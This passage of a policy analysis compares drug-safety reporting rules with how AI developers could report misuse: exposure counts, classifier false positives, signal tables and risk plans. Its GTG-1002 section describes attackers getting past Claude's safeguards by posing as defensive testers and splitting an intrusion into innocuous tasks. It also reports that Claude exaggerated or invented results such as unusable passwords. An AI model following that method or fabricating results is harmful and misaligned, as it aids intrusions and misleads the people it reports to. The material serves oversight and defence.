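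The value of more frequent reports depends on the type of misuse. Fraud and spam are probably common enough for monthly figures to be informative. Biological misuse is much rarer, or at least found much less often. Anthropic described five biology cases over about nine months, and even if the true number were several times higher, a single quarter would contain only a few. Cumulative data would help with these cases, but reporting more often would not make the evidence grow any faster.

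The EU's assessment of a drug report can take up to 134 days, so a regulator that took that long would receive the next quarterly report before finishing the last one. The vaccine arrangement looks better suited to AI. A developer could file a full report every six months and a short table of new cases and enforcement actions every month or two. The regulator would check the table for sudden changes.

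Drug safety reports become less frequent as a drug ages, because more patients and more years of use usually leave less to discover. AI misuse reports should not follow this pattern, since a model can become more dangerous with age as people find new ways to misuse it. Longer intervals might be reasonable for a developer whose models have few users or limited abilities, but a model's age alone would not justify them.

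### Reports after a new capability or wider access

An ad hoc report would be useful when something changes between scheduled dates. The clearest cases are a new ability, such as operating a computer for hours without supervision, and wider access, such as opening a restricted model to the public. Both resemble a new use for a drug, which exposes more patients to it.

A drug regulator knows when a new use begins because the company needs the regulator's approval. An AI developer can add an ability or open access without asking anyone, so a reporting rule tied to such changes would have to name events that outsiders can see, or require the developer to tell the regulator on the day of the change. A trigger that depended on the developer's view of whether a change was significant would have the same weakness as the EU Code's exception to its six-monthly updates.

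A report written on the day of release would have no misuse to describe, so it would be another risk forecast like those developers already publish. Drug regulators usually shorten the next reporting interval after a major change. For AI, a first cut-off 30 days after the release, with the report due two or three weeks later, would give the developer some real cases to describe while the release was still recent.

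The triggers would have to be narrow. If every new version counted, a developer that released one every three months would file quarterly reports on irregular dates, and its figures would be harder to compare with other companies'. EMA advises assessors to bring a scheduled drug report forward only rarely, but for centrally authorised drugs they can order the company to send further data on an important safety issue within two to six months. An AI regulator without that power would have to rely more on ad hoc reports.

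## The counts: how much use, how many cases, and what a rate means

A regular schedule helps only if readers can compare figures from one report to the next. Drug companies therefore have to estimate how many people took the drug, count the harms in standard categories, and explain how they arrived at both numbers. An AI developer would have to do the same for misuse. It could measure use more easily than a drug company can, but counting the harmful cases would be much harder.

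### Patients and patient-time

Section 5 of the periodic report covers exposure. The company estimates how many people have taken the drug in clinical trials, and how many patients have taken it on the market, both since the last report and since the first approval. Under the ICH guideline that EMA published, the company should give the number of patients if it can. Otherwise it can use patient-days or prescriptions, and it may use sales figures, such as tonnes of the substance, only if it has none of these. It also breaks the total down by age, sex, dose, region and the illness treated.

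Patient-time is the number of patients multiplied by how long they took the drug. A thousand people who take a drug for a year and 12,000 who take it for a month each add up to 1,000 patient-years. This measure works well if the risk stays about the same from month to month. If most liver injuries happen in the first month, the 12,000 will have about twelve times as many, even though the patient-years are equal.

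The company has to describe its method and the method's limits, and should use the same method in every report. If it changes the method, the report that introduces the change must give the figures calculated both ways. Otherwise, a drug could seem to become safer just because the company had started counting patients more generously. EMA's *Explanatory Note to GVP Module VII* (2026) acknowledges that exposure data are often hard to obtain and validate, and tells companies to explain any mismatch between the cumulative exposure in one report and the next.

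Section 5.2 of the guideline already covers misuse. If a company learns of patterns of overdose, abuse or misuse that affect how to read the safety data, it has to describe them briefly and give numbers if it has any. The guideline does not require a misuse rate because these patterns are context for the safety data.

### A shared dictionary of harms

Section 6 contains tables of cases. Companies generally classify the cases with MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities, which gives each medical event a standard name called a preferred term. If one doctor writes "liver failure" and another writes "hepatic failure", both cases go in the same row. The tables group preferred terms by organ system, and the company must state which version of the dictionary it used.

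Even a good dictionary can put related cases under different headings. MedDRA lists a rise in the enzyme alanine aminotransferase, which can indicate liver damage, under "Investigations" with other test results, so someone who looked only at liver diseases would miss it. MedDRA therefore has standard queries, which are ready-made sets of terms related to one condition.

For each term, the table for marketed drugs shows serious and non-serious reactions in separate columns, with interval and cumulative totals side by side. It also separates cases that doctors and patients reported on their own initiative from cases found in studies. The tables for clinical trials also show how many serious events happened to people on a placebo or a comparison drug, so a reader can see how many would probably have happened anyway.

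The company gives its conclusions in section 16.4, not in the tables. There it describes each important risk using all the data since the drug's launch. It gives the number of cases, the extent of use, and the absolute and relative risk where it can estimate them, and says how precise each figure is.

### Most reactions go unreported

Doctors and patients report only a small fraction of the reactions that occur. The systematic review *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) covered 37 studies from 12 countries, each of which had looked intensively for reactions. In the median study, 94% of those reactions had never reached the ordinary reporting system, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. Serious reactions went unreported somewhat less often in general practice, at 80%, but not in hospitals, where the figure was 95%.

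Suppose a company receives 60 reports of a reaction to its drug. If 94% of cases go unreported, the true total is 1,000. If 82% go unreported, it is about 330, and if 98% do, it is 3,000. The company can't tell which percentage applies to its drug, so the 60 reports are consistent with true totals that differ by a factor of nine.

*Use of the Capture-Recapture Method* (Rey, Gras and colleagues, 2022) estimated the shortfall in reports at a university hospital in Amiens, France, using a technique that ecologists developed for counting animals. A pharmacologist searched the records of patients with acute kidney injury in the first half of 2019 and found 445 cases in which a drug was at least a possible cause. The national reporting database had 36 cases from the same hospital and months, and the search had found 27 of them, or three-quarters. If it found three-quarters of all cases, the true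 total was 445 divided by 0.75, or about 593. Doctors had reported 6% of these, although French health professionals have a legal duty to report.

The reported cases were also more severe. About 28% of those patients needed dialysis, compared with 7% of the patients found only by the record search. Someone who relied on the reports would have thought drug-induced kidney injury was much rarer and much more severe than it was.

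Even severe reactions can go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a severe skin reaction, in which 4% of the episodes reached the national monitoring programme. Staff at one Australian centre had reported about 72% of 81 severe skin reactions, so no single correction factor for under-reporting would work for both.

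Reporting can also change while the danger stays the same. Dubrall, Domgörgen and colleagues (2026), in *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, divided each year's reports by the number of patients with outpatient prescriptions. The rate rose from 5.6 reports per 10,000 patients in 2017 to 12.3 in 2018, while the rate for serious reactions remained stable. Given the timing, the most likely reason is an EU rule that companies must forward non-serious reports to the EU database. The rule's transition period ended in November 2017. More often, researchers can't separate the effects of media attention, new rules and a drug's novelty on reporting, as *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents* explains.

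*Spontaneous adverse drug reactions reported in a thirteen-year pharmacovigilance program* points out that spontaneous reports alone are not enough to work out how often a reaction occurs. They are still useful for noticing something new, but a rate based on them depends on people's willingness to report as well as on the drug.

### Accounts, conversations, tokens or hours

A drug company has to estimate how many people took its tablets, but an AI developer that runs its models on its own servers can count accounts and conversations almost exactly. If a developer lets others download its model, the number of downloads is an even poorer guide to use than the tonnes of a drug sold. Use of an AI model can also be measured in several ways, and one measure can rise while another falls.

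Suppose a developer confirms 1,000 fraud cases in the first half of the year and 1,500 in the second. Over the same period, its accounts grow from 10 million to 12 million and its conversations from 100 million to 150 million. Customers also start using the model for long programming tasks, so tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes, triple from 200 billion to 600 billion.

| Fraud cases | First half | Second half | Change |
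|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 1,500 | Up 50% |
| Per million accounts | 100 | 125 | Up 25% |
| Per million conversations | 10 | 10 | None |
| Per billion tokens | 5 | 2.5 | Down 50% |

All four rows are correct. If a developer could choose its measure each time, it could report an improvement in almost any half-year, so the drug rule on consistent methods matters even more for AI misuse reports.

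Each measure also has a weakness. The number of accounts may not match the number of users, because one operator can open hundreds of accounts and a whole office can share one. A conversation can be a question about a recipe or an eight-hour programming session. Tokens are the worst choice for most kinds of misuse, because a few business customers whose software reads large files all day can outweigh everyone else. Agent hours, the time a model spends working on a task by itself, suit hacking better than fraud, but a faster model gets more done in an hour.

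Ideally, every report would give the number of accounts and conversations, plus agent hours for products in which the model works alone. The developer should then divide each product's cases by that product's use, as drug companies break exposure down by illness and dose. Otherwise a surge in ordinary chat would lower the hacking rate even if the amount of hacking stayed the same.

The total in the table's first row should always appear next to the rates. In a drug report, the people in the denominator are the ones who may be hurt, so patients can use the rate to help judge their own risk. But most victims of AI misuse are not users of the system. If a developer's users triple and its fraud rate halves, the number of frauds still rises by 50%, and victims would care about that increase.

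### What counts as one case

A developer can count misuse by the exchange (one request and its answer), by the account, or by the campaign, meaning all the activity of one person or group. The choice can change the total enormously. If each message were a case, the 2.36 million messages from the fake dating apps in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report would outweigh everything else in the report, but if each campaign were a case, the whole operation would count the same as a student who wrote a single phishing email.

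Counting accounts can overstate the number of offenders. If a developer bans an operator who then returns with ten new accounts, the count rises by ten although no new offender has appeared. Counting campaigns avoids this, but investigators have to decide which accounts belong together, and they will sometimes be wrong. If they later find that two campaigns were one, the cumulative total falls. A drug company has to explain such a discrepancy in its exposure figures, and an AI developer could do the same for its case counts.

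Misuse reports should give all three levels together, for example "one campaign, 40 accounts, 2.36 million exchanges", and use the campaign as the main unit wherever investigators can establish one. Drug safety reporting separates levels in a similar way, since one patient can have several reactions. EMA allows the numbers in a report's text to differ from those in its tables, but companies must explain any difference large enough to change a conclusion.

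Double counting across companies is harder to fix. If one group uses models from two developers, both will report it, and a regulator who adds up their totals will count it twice. The Amiens researchers could match cases between their two sources because they had access to the original medical records. An AI regulator would need comparable records, such as shared technical details of each campaign, which developers already exchange to some extent when they warn one another.

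AI misuse also has no shared dictionary of terms like MedDRA. One developer could correctly file a romance scam under fraud and another under impersonation. Such a dictionary would need broad headings, precise terms beneath them, a rule for cases that fit more than one term, and a version number. Borrowing categories from another field may not work. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), which covers only some features of Claude.ai, uses templates required by the EU's law on online platforms. Anthropic notes that these templates do not always suit a service like Claude.ai.

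### Anthropic's figures on banned accounts

Apart from its threat reports, Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans in each half-year. The figures come from its Transparency Hub in February 2025 and from its updates in August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026.

| Period | Banned accounts | Rules that Anthropic lists as grounds for action |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | Usage policy |
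| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | Usage policy |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | Usage policy, terms of service, supported-region policy |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | The same as in the previous period |

The last figure is nearly eight times the one before. Misuse may have risen, but Anthropic may also have gained users, caught more automated sign-ups or enforced its regional limits more strictly. The wider list of rules can't explain the jump, because Anthropic was already using it in the previous period. Because of that list, though, the total may include people whose only violation was using Claude from a country where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic gives no total number of accounts, so readers cannot calculate a rate.

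A change in detection method makes Anthropic's figures on child sexual abuse material harder to compare over time. The company sent 613 items to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports, in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second. For the first period, Anthropic describes a method that compares files with a database of known images. For the second, it also mentions classifiers, which can recognise uncatalogued images. Some of the eightfold rise is therefore probably due to better detection. Under the drug rule, Anthropic would also have reported how many items the old method would have found in the second half of 2025, so that readers could compare the two periods.

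Appeals are only a weak check on whether bans are correct. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, about 3% of the appeals and 0.1% of all bans. The share of mistaken bans could be higher than 0.1%, since many people who lose an account unfairly won't appeal.

### Why most flags are false

Developers find much of the misuse of their systems with classifiers, and even a very accurate classifier produces misleading totals when misuse is rare. Two measures describe its accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless ones it does not flag.

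Suppose a developer has 100 million conversations in a reporting interval, of which 1,000 are harmful, and a classifier with 80% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. The classifier flags 800 of the harmful conversations and about 100,000 of the harmless ones (0.1% of 99,999,000). Fewer than 1% of the roughly 100,800 flags are real cases. If the developer reported every flag as misuse, it would overstate the number of cases about a hundredfold.

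Changes in the published number of flags would also mostly reflect the classifier's mistakes, not changes in misuse. If harmful conversations doubled to 2,000, the classifier would catch 1,600 of them, but the total number of flags would rise by less than 1%. If misuse stayed the same and the developer improved specificity to 99.99%, the total would fall by almost 90%.

Counting only confirmed cases solves this problem, but the count still depends on the classifier's sensitivity. If the developer switches from a classifier with 50% sensitivity to the one above, it finds 800 real cases instead of 500, an increase of 60%, although the number of harmful conversations has not changed. The same thing happened in Germany when the duty to forward reports widened.

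When misuse is rare, a developer cannot reliably correct the number of flags with a formula, because nobody can measure specificity precisely enough on real traffic. The formula subtracts the expected false alarms and divides the rest by the sensitivity (strictly, by sensitivity plus specificity minus one). If the specificity were 99.899% and the developer believed it was 99.9%, there would be 1,000 extra false alarms, and the formula would give about 2,250 harmful conversations instead of 1,000.

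A better method is to have people check a random sample of the flags. If reviewers read 1,000 of the 100,800, they should find about eight real cases. They would then estimate about 800 in total, with a 95% range of roughly 400 to 1,600. The range is wide, but the developer can narrow it by reading more of the flags that the classifier rated most suspicious. Sampling would also spare the regulator from handling the raw flags. Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025), in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, expect supervisors to receive more reports of AI risk than they can process.

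Published rates vary as much as this arithmetic suggests. Cebrian and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations, of which more than 150,000 are labeled as toxic. That is about 15%, but much toxic content harms nobody. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) measures hostile and coercive messages to chatbots using a word list and a content-moderation system. At least one of the two flagged 4.96% of users' messages and 6.82% of conversations, so the rate depends on the unit even when the data are the same. The word list flagged 2.12% of messages and the moderation system 3.65%, so both flagged only about one in six of the messages that either flagged.

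The same study checked how often the word list was right. Only 1.3% of the list's hate speech flags were correct, and the researchers treat that category as noise. For jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards, the rate fell slightly after correction, from 0.43% of messages to 0.35%. This is probably the closest of these figures to a misuse rate with a stated method, but many people try jailbreaks out of curiosity and do no harm.

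### Estimating what the classifier missed

The count of confirmed cases leaves out the 200 harmful conversations that the classifier missed. Reviewers can look for these by reading conversations chosen at random. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) did this for a mental health chatbot. Clinicians read 600 conversations drawn at random from 20,000, without knowing the results of the automated checks, and looked for people at risk of suicide or self-harm who had received no crisis information. If reviewers find no such cases among 600 conversations, the true rate is probably below 3/600, or 0.5%.

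That limit means at most about 100 failures in 20,000 conversations, which is informative, but in 100 million conversations it would mean up to 500,000. Reviewers would have to read about 1.5 million conversations to have a 95% chance of finding even one of the 200 missed cases in the example.

A developer could instead borrow the Amiens method. Suppose the developer's classifiers find 400 fraud accounts, while banks, victims and other companies report 50, and 20 accounts are on both lists. The classifiers found 20 of the 50 accounts that outsiders reported, or 40%. If they also found 40% of all fraud accounts, the total is about 1,000. The method assumes that the two sources are independent, which is doubtful here. A skilled fraudster may go unnoticed by both the classifiers and the victims, which would make the estimate too low.

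Testers could also send the system harmful requests of their own and count how many it catches. This is the most practical way to measure sensitivity, but it only covers tricks the testers know. Real attackers change their methods when a classifier starts to catch them, so a sensitivity of 80% in January may be much lower by June.

### Privacy and traffic that nobody can check

If staff read every flag in the example, they would read about 100,000 harmless private conversations to find 800 harmful ones. Sampling reduces this to about 1,000, which is a good reason to prefer it whatever the budget. Reading random conversations to find missed cases is more intrusive still, because no one in the sample is under suspicion. *Beyond Simulations* makes no estimate for users who had not consented. Relying on consent would not work well for measuring misuse, because the people of most interest would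 refuse.

Drug companies handle a similar conflict by sending less personal detail. EMA tells them to limit information on individual patients to what the analysis needs, and normally to leave out initials, dates of birth and patient numbers. An AI developer could likewise send totals and coded account numbers to the regulator, and keep the conversations for an inspector who has a reason to see them.

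Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the developer does not store their requests or the model's answers. A classifier can still check this traffic as it passes, if the contract allows it, and the developer can keep a count of the flags. But nobody can later read a flagged conversation to see whether the flag was right, or run an improved classifier over old traffic. Ordinary deletion schedules cause a milder version of this problem. If a developer deletes logs after 30 days and introduces a new classifier in June, it can't recalculate the figures for January. It could run the old and new classifiers side by side for a month and publish both results, which would satisfy the drug rule on changes of method.

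Sometimes there are no flags because the filter isn't running. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers did not run between May 2025 and April 2026 on its human feedback platforms, where contractors rate the model's answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The classifiers flagged none of them, and a reader who knew only the number of flags would have taken that as a good sign.

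A developer should therefore divide its cases by the traffic it checked. If it has 100 million conversations, checks only 70 million and finds 800 cases, the rate is 11.4 per million, not 8. It would still have to describe the other 30 million, because their users may behave differently. Large companies with zero-retention contracts may be more trustworthy than the average user, while a criminal who knew which traffic nobody checks would try to get access to it.

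### What makes two reports comparable

Suppose two developers each have 100 million conversations and each confirm 800 harmful ones. The first has a classifier that catches 80% of misuse, so it really had 1,000 cases. The second catches only 40%, so it had 2,000. If the second developer then improves its classifier to match the first, its count rises to 1,600, and misuse appears to have doubled even though the number of actual cases hasn't changed. To avoid this mistake, a regulator would need each report to disclose the following.

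| Figure or rule | Error that it prevents |
|---|---|
| Accounts and conversations, by product | Choosing whichever measure of use gives the best rate |
| Share of traffic checked, for each type of misuse | Treating unchecked traffic as harmless |
| Flags, flags reviewed and cases confirmed | Treating false alarms as misuse |
| Estimated sensitivity and how the developer tested it | Punishing the company that looks hardest |
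| Rule for linking accounts into campaigns | Counting one operator many times |
| Version of the shared dictionary | Comparing categories with different meanings |
| Both sets of figures whenever a method changes | Mistaking a new method for a trend |

Sensitivity is the most important figure, but it is also the hardest to compare because each developer would want to test itself on cases it knows it can catch. A regulator could keep its own set of test requests, use it on every company and replace the requests regularly. The results would have to stay confidential, since criminals could use a public list of what each classifier misses to choose a company.

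## The signal table: opening, evaluating and closing a concern

Counts can show a drug company that something may have changed, but people still have to decide whether the change points to a new harm. Companies list these open questions in a table in section 15 of the periodic report and explain in section 16 how they settled them.

The ICH guideline that EMA published divides the report into 20 sections:

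| Sections | Contents |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | (1) Introduction; (2) worldwide approval status; (3) actions taken for safety reasons; (4) changes to the reference safety information |
| 5–6 | (5) Exposure and patterns of use; (6) summary tables of cases |
| 7–10 | (7) Clinical trials; (8) non-interventional studies; (9) other trials and sources; (10) laboratory and animal data |
| 11–14 | (11) Literature; (12) other periodic reports; (13) lack of efficacy in controlled trials; (14) late-breaking information |
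| 15–16 | (15) Overview of signals; (16) evaluation of signals and risks |
| 17–18 | (17) Evaluation of benefits; (18) integrated benefit-risk analysis |
| 19–20 | (19) Conclusions and actions; (20) appendices |

The company has to complete every section, even if only to say it has nothing to report. In sections 7 to 13 it mostly sorts the evidence by source, so the same suspected reaction may appear under both clinical trials and literature. In section 15 it brings that evidence together in one row.

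### What counts as a signal

A signal is information suggesting that a drug may have an effect nobody had linked to it, or that a known effect has a new aspect. The possibility must also be likely enough to justify checking. A signal can come from a large study, a few similar cases, a single well-documented case or a regulator's question about a possible harm.

Companies and regulators search databases of suspected reactions for harms reported unusually often with one drug. Someone has to validate such an excess by looking at the cases behind it before the company lists it as a signal. Suppose 20 of 1,000 reports for a blood pressure drug mention a stroke, which is 2%, against 1% for all other drugs. The excess may mean nothing, because people with high blood pressure have more strokes anyway. The percentage also depends on what else patients report. If 500 people had not reported a mild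 headache, the share would be 4% with the same 20 strokes.

This first screening is a weak point because the company does it alone and the periodic report does not have to mention what it screened out. Regulators can partly compensate because they have the EU's own database of suspected reactions and can ask about a pattern the company ignored. An AI regulator would find this harder, since the developer holds most of the evidence of misuse.

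### One row of the table

Each row has eight entries:

- a short description of the signal
- the date the company noticed it
- its status, either ongoing or closed
- the date the company closed it, if it has
- the source
- a summary of the key data
- any further evaluation planned
- the action taken or planned

The guideline includes a sample row about Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe reaction in which the skin blisters and peels. The company already knew that its drug could cause a rash, but nobody had developed the syndrome in the trials before approval. Within six months of approval, it received four reports in which there was no other apparent explanation and the delay between taking the drug and falling ill was plausible. The company followed up the reports, visited one hospital, had a dermatologist review every case and searched the literature.

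The company then closed the signal because it had concluded that the risk was real. It added a warning to the drug's safety information, wrote to cancer specialists, updated the risk management plan and planned a survey six months after the letter to check whether the letter had worked. "Closed" means only that the company has finished its evaluation, and the drug could still cause the syndrome.

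### The possible outcomes

A company can close a signal by refuting it or by classifying it as a potential or identified risk. A potential risk is a harm that the company has some reason to suspect, for example because it appeared in animals or similar drugs cause it, but has not confirmed. An identified risk has adequate evidence behind it, such as a clear difference from placebo in a well-designed trial.

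The European Medicines Agency's April 2026 explanatory note sets out what a company should provide when it closes a signal. The company has to review all the data since the drug's launch, not just the latest interval, and weigh the evidence for and against a causal link. For individual cases, it looks at how soon the reaction began, whether it stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug, and whether it came back when the patient started again. The company cannot reject a case only because the reporting doctor thought the drug was not responsible.

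The company also has to give its search terms, since doctors may use different names for the same or closely related conditions. A search for juvenile idiopathic arthritis could miss cases recorded as Still's disease. If the company decides the risk is real, it must explain why this does or does not change the balance of benefit and risk. Some companies have mentioned deaths in an evaluation without explaining them, and the assessors replied with several questions.

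If the evidence is too weak to refute or confirm the signal, the company follows it up in the next report, or through a faster procedure if the possible harm is serious. If the next evaluation is also inconclusive, regulators decide case by case whether to continue. They consider how serious the harm would be, how many people take the drug and how much the result could matter to the balance of benefit and risk.

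Once the EMA's safety committee, the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC), agrees that a signal is refuted, the company should not have to keep following it up as a precaution. The company returns to routine monitoring, and new evidence can reopen the question. New evidence about a known risk can also be a new signal. For example, a company may know that its drug causes harmless rises in liver enzymes and then learn of a patient with liver failure. Evidence that a known risk is more common in some group of patients is also a new signal.

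Regulators sometimes ask a company to watch a topic that is not yet a signal. The company reports its findings in section 15, and if its review found nothing, it can propose to stop. If the assessors disagree, they must give their scientific reasons in the assessment report.

### Why a listed signal stays visible

If a company lists a possible link to stroke as ongoing at its June cut-off, its December report has to list the signal again, either as ongoing or as closed with an evaluation in section 16. The regulator has both reports, so it can see if the row is missing. The company can take years to evaluate the signal, but it can't remove it from the table without giving its reasons.

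The signal table is probably the most useful part of the periodic report for AI misuse reporting, because nobody expects a developer's threat report to account for every case in the previous one.

The guarantee has limits even for drugs. A row can stay "ongoing" for a long time, although the company should give an expected completion date if it knows one. Refuted signals also leave the table after the report in which the company closes them. Important confirmed risks remain in the report because section 16 starts with a summary of the important risks already known at the beginning of the interval. The company has to assess any significant new information about each of them.

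### A published misuse case in the same table

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is detailed enough to try out the row. It describes how a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, and considers sponsored by the Chinese state, used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning a network to breaking into it.

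The table below uses only the November 2025 report.

| Field | Published information on GTG-1002 | Answerable? |
|---|---|---|
| Description | State-sponsored group used Claude Code to break into organisations, with little human direction | Yes |
| Date noticed | Mid-September 2025 | Yes |
| Status | Accounts banned; no word on whether the investigation is over or the group is still active | No |
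| Date closed | None given | No |
| Source | Anthropic's own detection, which the sustained activity eventually triggered | Partly; no start date for the campaign |
| Key data | About 30 targets and a "handful" of confirmed intrusions | Partly; no number of accounts or conversations |
| Further evaluation planned | Prototypes for early detection and new ways to investigate large operations | Partly; no plan to look for this group again |
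| Action taken or planned | Accounts banned, classifiers improved, authorities and affected organisations notified | Yes, but with no evidence of the effect |

The two fields that cannot be filled in both concern closure. Anthropic investigated for ten days and banned accounts as it found them, so it had probably finished responding to the accounts it knew about by the end of September. But a drug company would also have to state whether it considered the signal closed and on what evidence.

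Claude often exaggerated its results during the attacks and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. A developer that counted successful break-ins from the model's own records would therefore count too many. Anthropic reports only the intrusions that its investigators validated, which is the right figure for the table's key data.

In Anthropic's later publication *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) compared GTG-1002 with hundreds of other accounts that the company had banned for hacking. They scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding up the threat the user posed, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage. GTG-1002, which had broken into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, scored 100. Yet it used 30 of the attack techniques in a standard catalogue, about as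 many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones. It stood out because it had Claude link the techniques together without waiting for a person. A developer that screened for signals by counting techniques could have missed its most dangerous case.

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report refers to "GTG-10002, as previously reported", which is probably GTG-1002 with an extra zero. The June analysis at one point mistakenly dates the disruption to November 2025, the month Anthropic announced the case. These small errors make it harder to follow a case over time. A table with one fixed identifier and one set of dates for each case would prevent them.

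### A campaign and its method

A single campaign is closer to one patient's case than to a signal, because a signal is a suspicion about the drug itself. In the GTG-1002 campaign, the signal was a weakness in Claude's safeguards. The attackers claimed to work for security companies running defensive tests, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. A developer should list this method and the group in separate rows, because closing each one requires different evidence.

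Anthropic could have closed the row for the method within weeks as an identified risk, since it had confirmed that the method worked. The risk would then have appeared in every later report, along with any significant new evidence. By September 2026, Anthropic had found that the group's way of running attacks had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. Under the drug rules, a company that finds a known risk has become more common has to consider whether the increase is a new signal. This spread clearly would be one, and Anthropic would have to present the evidence, including how many of its cases involved the method.

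To remove the method from its list of risks, a developer would have to show that it no longer works. Testers could try it on every model the developer offers, with new cover stories and different ways of dividing up the work, because blocking only the cover story GTG-1002 used would be weak evidence that the method had stopped working.

Refuting a misuse signal raises a similar problem, because real security testers make many of the same requests as attackers. The drug rule about the reporting doctor's opinion applies well here. The developer should not close the row just because the user claims to have permission, but it could do so if the organisation under test confirmed that it had hired the user. Records from Anthropic's existing verification programme for defenders could settle some of these cases quickly.

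### When a ban does not end the activity

The row for the group is harder to close, because a ban stops only one account and the people behind it can open another or use someone else's. The September 2026 report includes a Bangladeshi operator who rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news, and a hacktivist who worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use Claude. Anthropic could not simply close the hacktivist's account, because the traffic came through its legitimate customers.

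Anthropic found evidence that GTG-1002 had handed its access to the victims' networks to other teams. Those teams could keep stealing data even if nobody in the group used Claude again. Closing this concern therefore depends partly on whether the victims have removed the intruders, which Anthropic would have to learn from the victims or the authorities.

Doctors can test whether a drug caused a reaction by stopping the drug and watching the patient. Banning an account is similar, except that the developer usually can't see what the user does next. Anthropic's investigation of a Kenyan influence operation began with a tip from OpenAI about people who had returned to OpenAI's platform after being caught. Without the tip, Anthropic might have missed them or found them much later.

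A quiet period is weak evidence for closing the row when the group is skilled. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a banned group has come back, and that the developer would catch it half the time in any six-month interval. If the group is back, it has a 25% chance of going unnoticed for a year. After a year without a sighting, the chance that it is back is still 50% (0.8 × 0.25 / (0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2)). The developer would need a better detector or other sources of information to lower this much further.

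The developer could close the row once it has traced the accounts it can find, warned the victims and other developers, and set up detection for the group's behaviour. The row should then record the outcome as "returned", "no return seen" or "unknown". The developer should use "ended" only when it has outside evidence, such as arrests. Anthropic already does part of this for the Bangladeshi operator. It expects him to try again and has built detections around his behaviour. If he returned, the developer would reopen the old row with its original date, so that readers could see how long the problem had lasted.

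Some rows would have to close without a firm answer. If a developer opened 40 rows every six months and never closed one, the table would have 400 after five years, too many to review properly. The EU approach to inconclusive signals offers a way to choose which rows to close. After two reports without an answer, the developer could close the row for a small-scale scammer and return to routine monitoring, but keep open the row for a group that had broken into government agencies.

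The regulator should have to agree to these decisions, as PRAC does for refuted drug signals, because a developer has an interest in keeping the table short. The regulator would also need to keep the ongoing rows confidential, so that a hacking group could not learn that investigators were still watching it.

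## The EU risk management plan: a standing list of risks, studies and measures

When a drug company confirms an important new risk, it must add the risk to the drug's risk management plan (RMP), along with the studies and measures that will deal with it. AI developers publish documents with a similar purpose, usually called safety frameworks. The main difference is that an EU regulator has to agree to a drug company's plan, while an AI developer writes its own framework and can change it at any time.

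### The seven parts of the plan

Module V of the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* (2017) sets the rules for what goes into a plan. Revision 2 took effect on 31 March 2017. EMA wanted shorter plans that concentrate on the most important risks. Von Bruchhausen and Schirp, who work on drug safety at Boehringer Ingelheim, note that some sections had grown too long and often contained duplicated material.

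| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| I. Product overview | The active substance, its approved uses, doses and forms |
| II. Safety specification | Who has the disease; laboratory and animal findings; who took the drug in trials and who was left out; experience since launch; potential for illegal misuse; the list of safety concerns |
| III. Pharmacovigilance plan | Routine monitoring and any extra safety studies, with deadlines |
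| IV. Plans for efficacy studies | Required studies of how well the drug works after approval |
| V. Risk minimisation measures | Steps to prevent or reduce each risk, and how the company will check that they work |
| VI. Summary | A short version of the plan for the public |
| VII. Annexes | Study protocols, follow-up questionnaires, details of extra measures, a record of changes to the plan |

Part II ends with the list of safety concerns, and most of the later parts depend on it. A drug may have dozens of known side effects, but only a few belong on the list. An identified risk qualifies if it is likely to affect the drug's balance of benefit and risk, and a potential risk qualifies if it would do so once confirmed. For example, a company mentions frequent mild headaches in the leaflet but leaves them off the list.

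Revision 2 also narrowed the category of missing information. A company now lists a group that its trials left out only if it has a scientific reason to think the drug's safety might differ in that group. For example, if the kidneys clear a drug from the body, the drug could build up in patients with severe kidney disease, so a company that excluded these patients would have good reason to list them.

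### A study or a measure for each concern

An important identified risk usually calls for further study, steps to reduce it, or both, while an important potential risk usually calls for study. Part V includes a table with a row for each safety concern, a column for measures, and a column for monitoring and studies. If a company had nothing planned for a risk, the regulator would immediately see the empty cells.

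In the ICH guideline's example of Stevens-Johnson syndrome, the new warning and the letter to cancer specialists would go in the column for measures, with the follow-up of new cases and the survey about the letter next to them.

The warning is a routine measure, because every drug has product information. The letter is an additional measure, one that goes beyond the label, pack size and prescription status that apply to any medicine. Most risks need only routine measures. The strictest additional measures limit who may receive the drug, as some REMS programmes do in the United States.

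Regulators can make the studies and additional measures conditions of the marketing authorisation, so a company that promised a study of liver injury by 2028 can't quietly drop it to save money.

Where relevant, Section 16 of the periodic report also covers whether the measures have been effective, and its findings can lead to a revised plan. From the record of changes in the plan's annexes, an assessor can see when the company added, reclassified or removed a concern.

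### Misuse for illegal purposes

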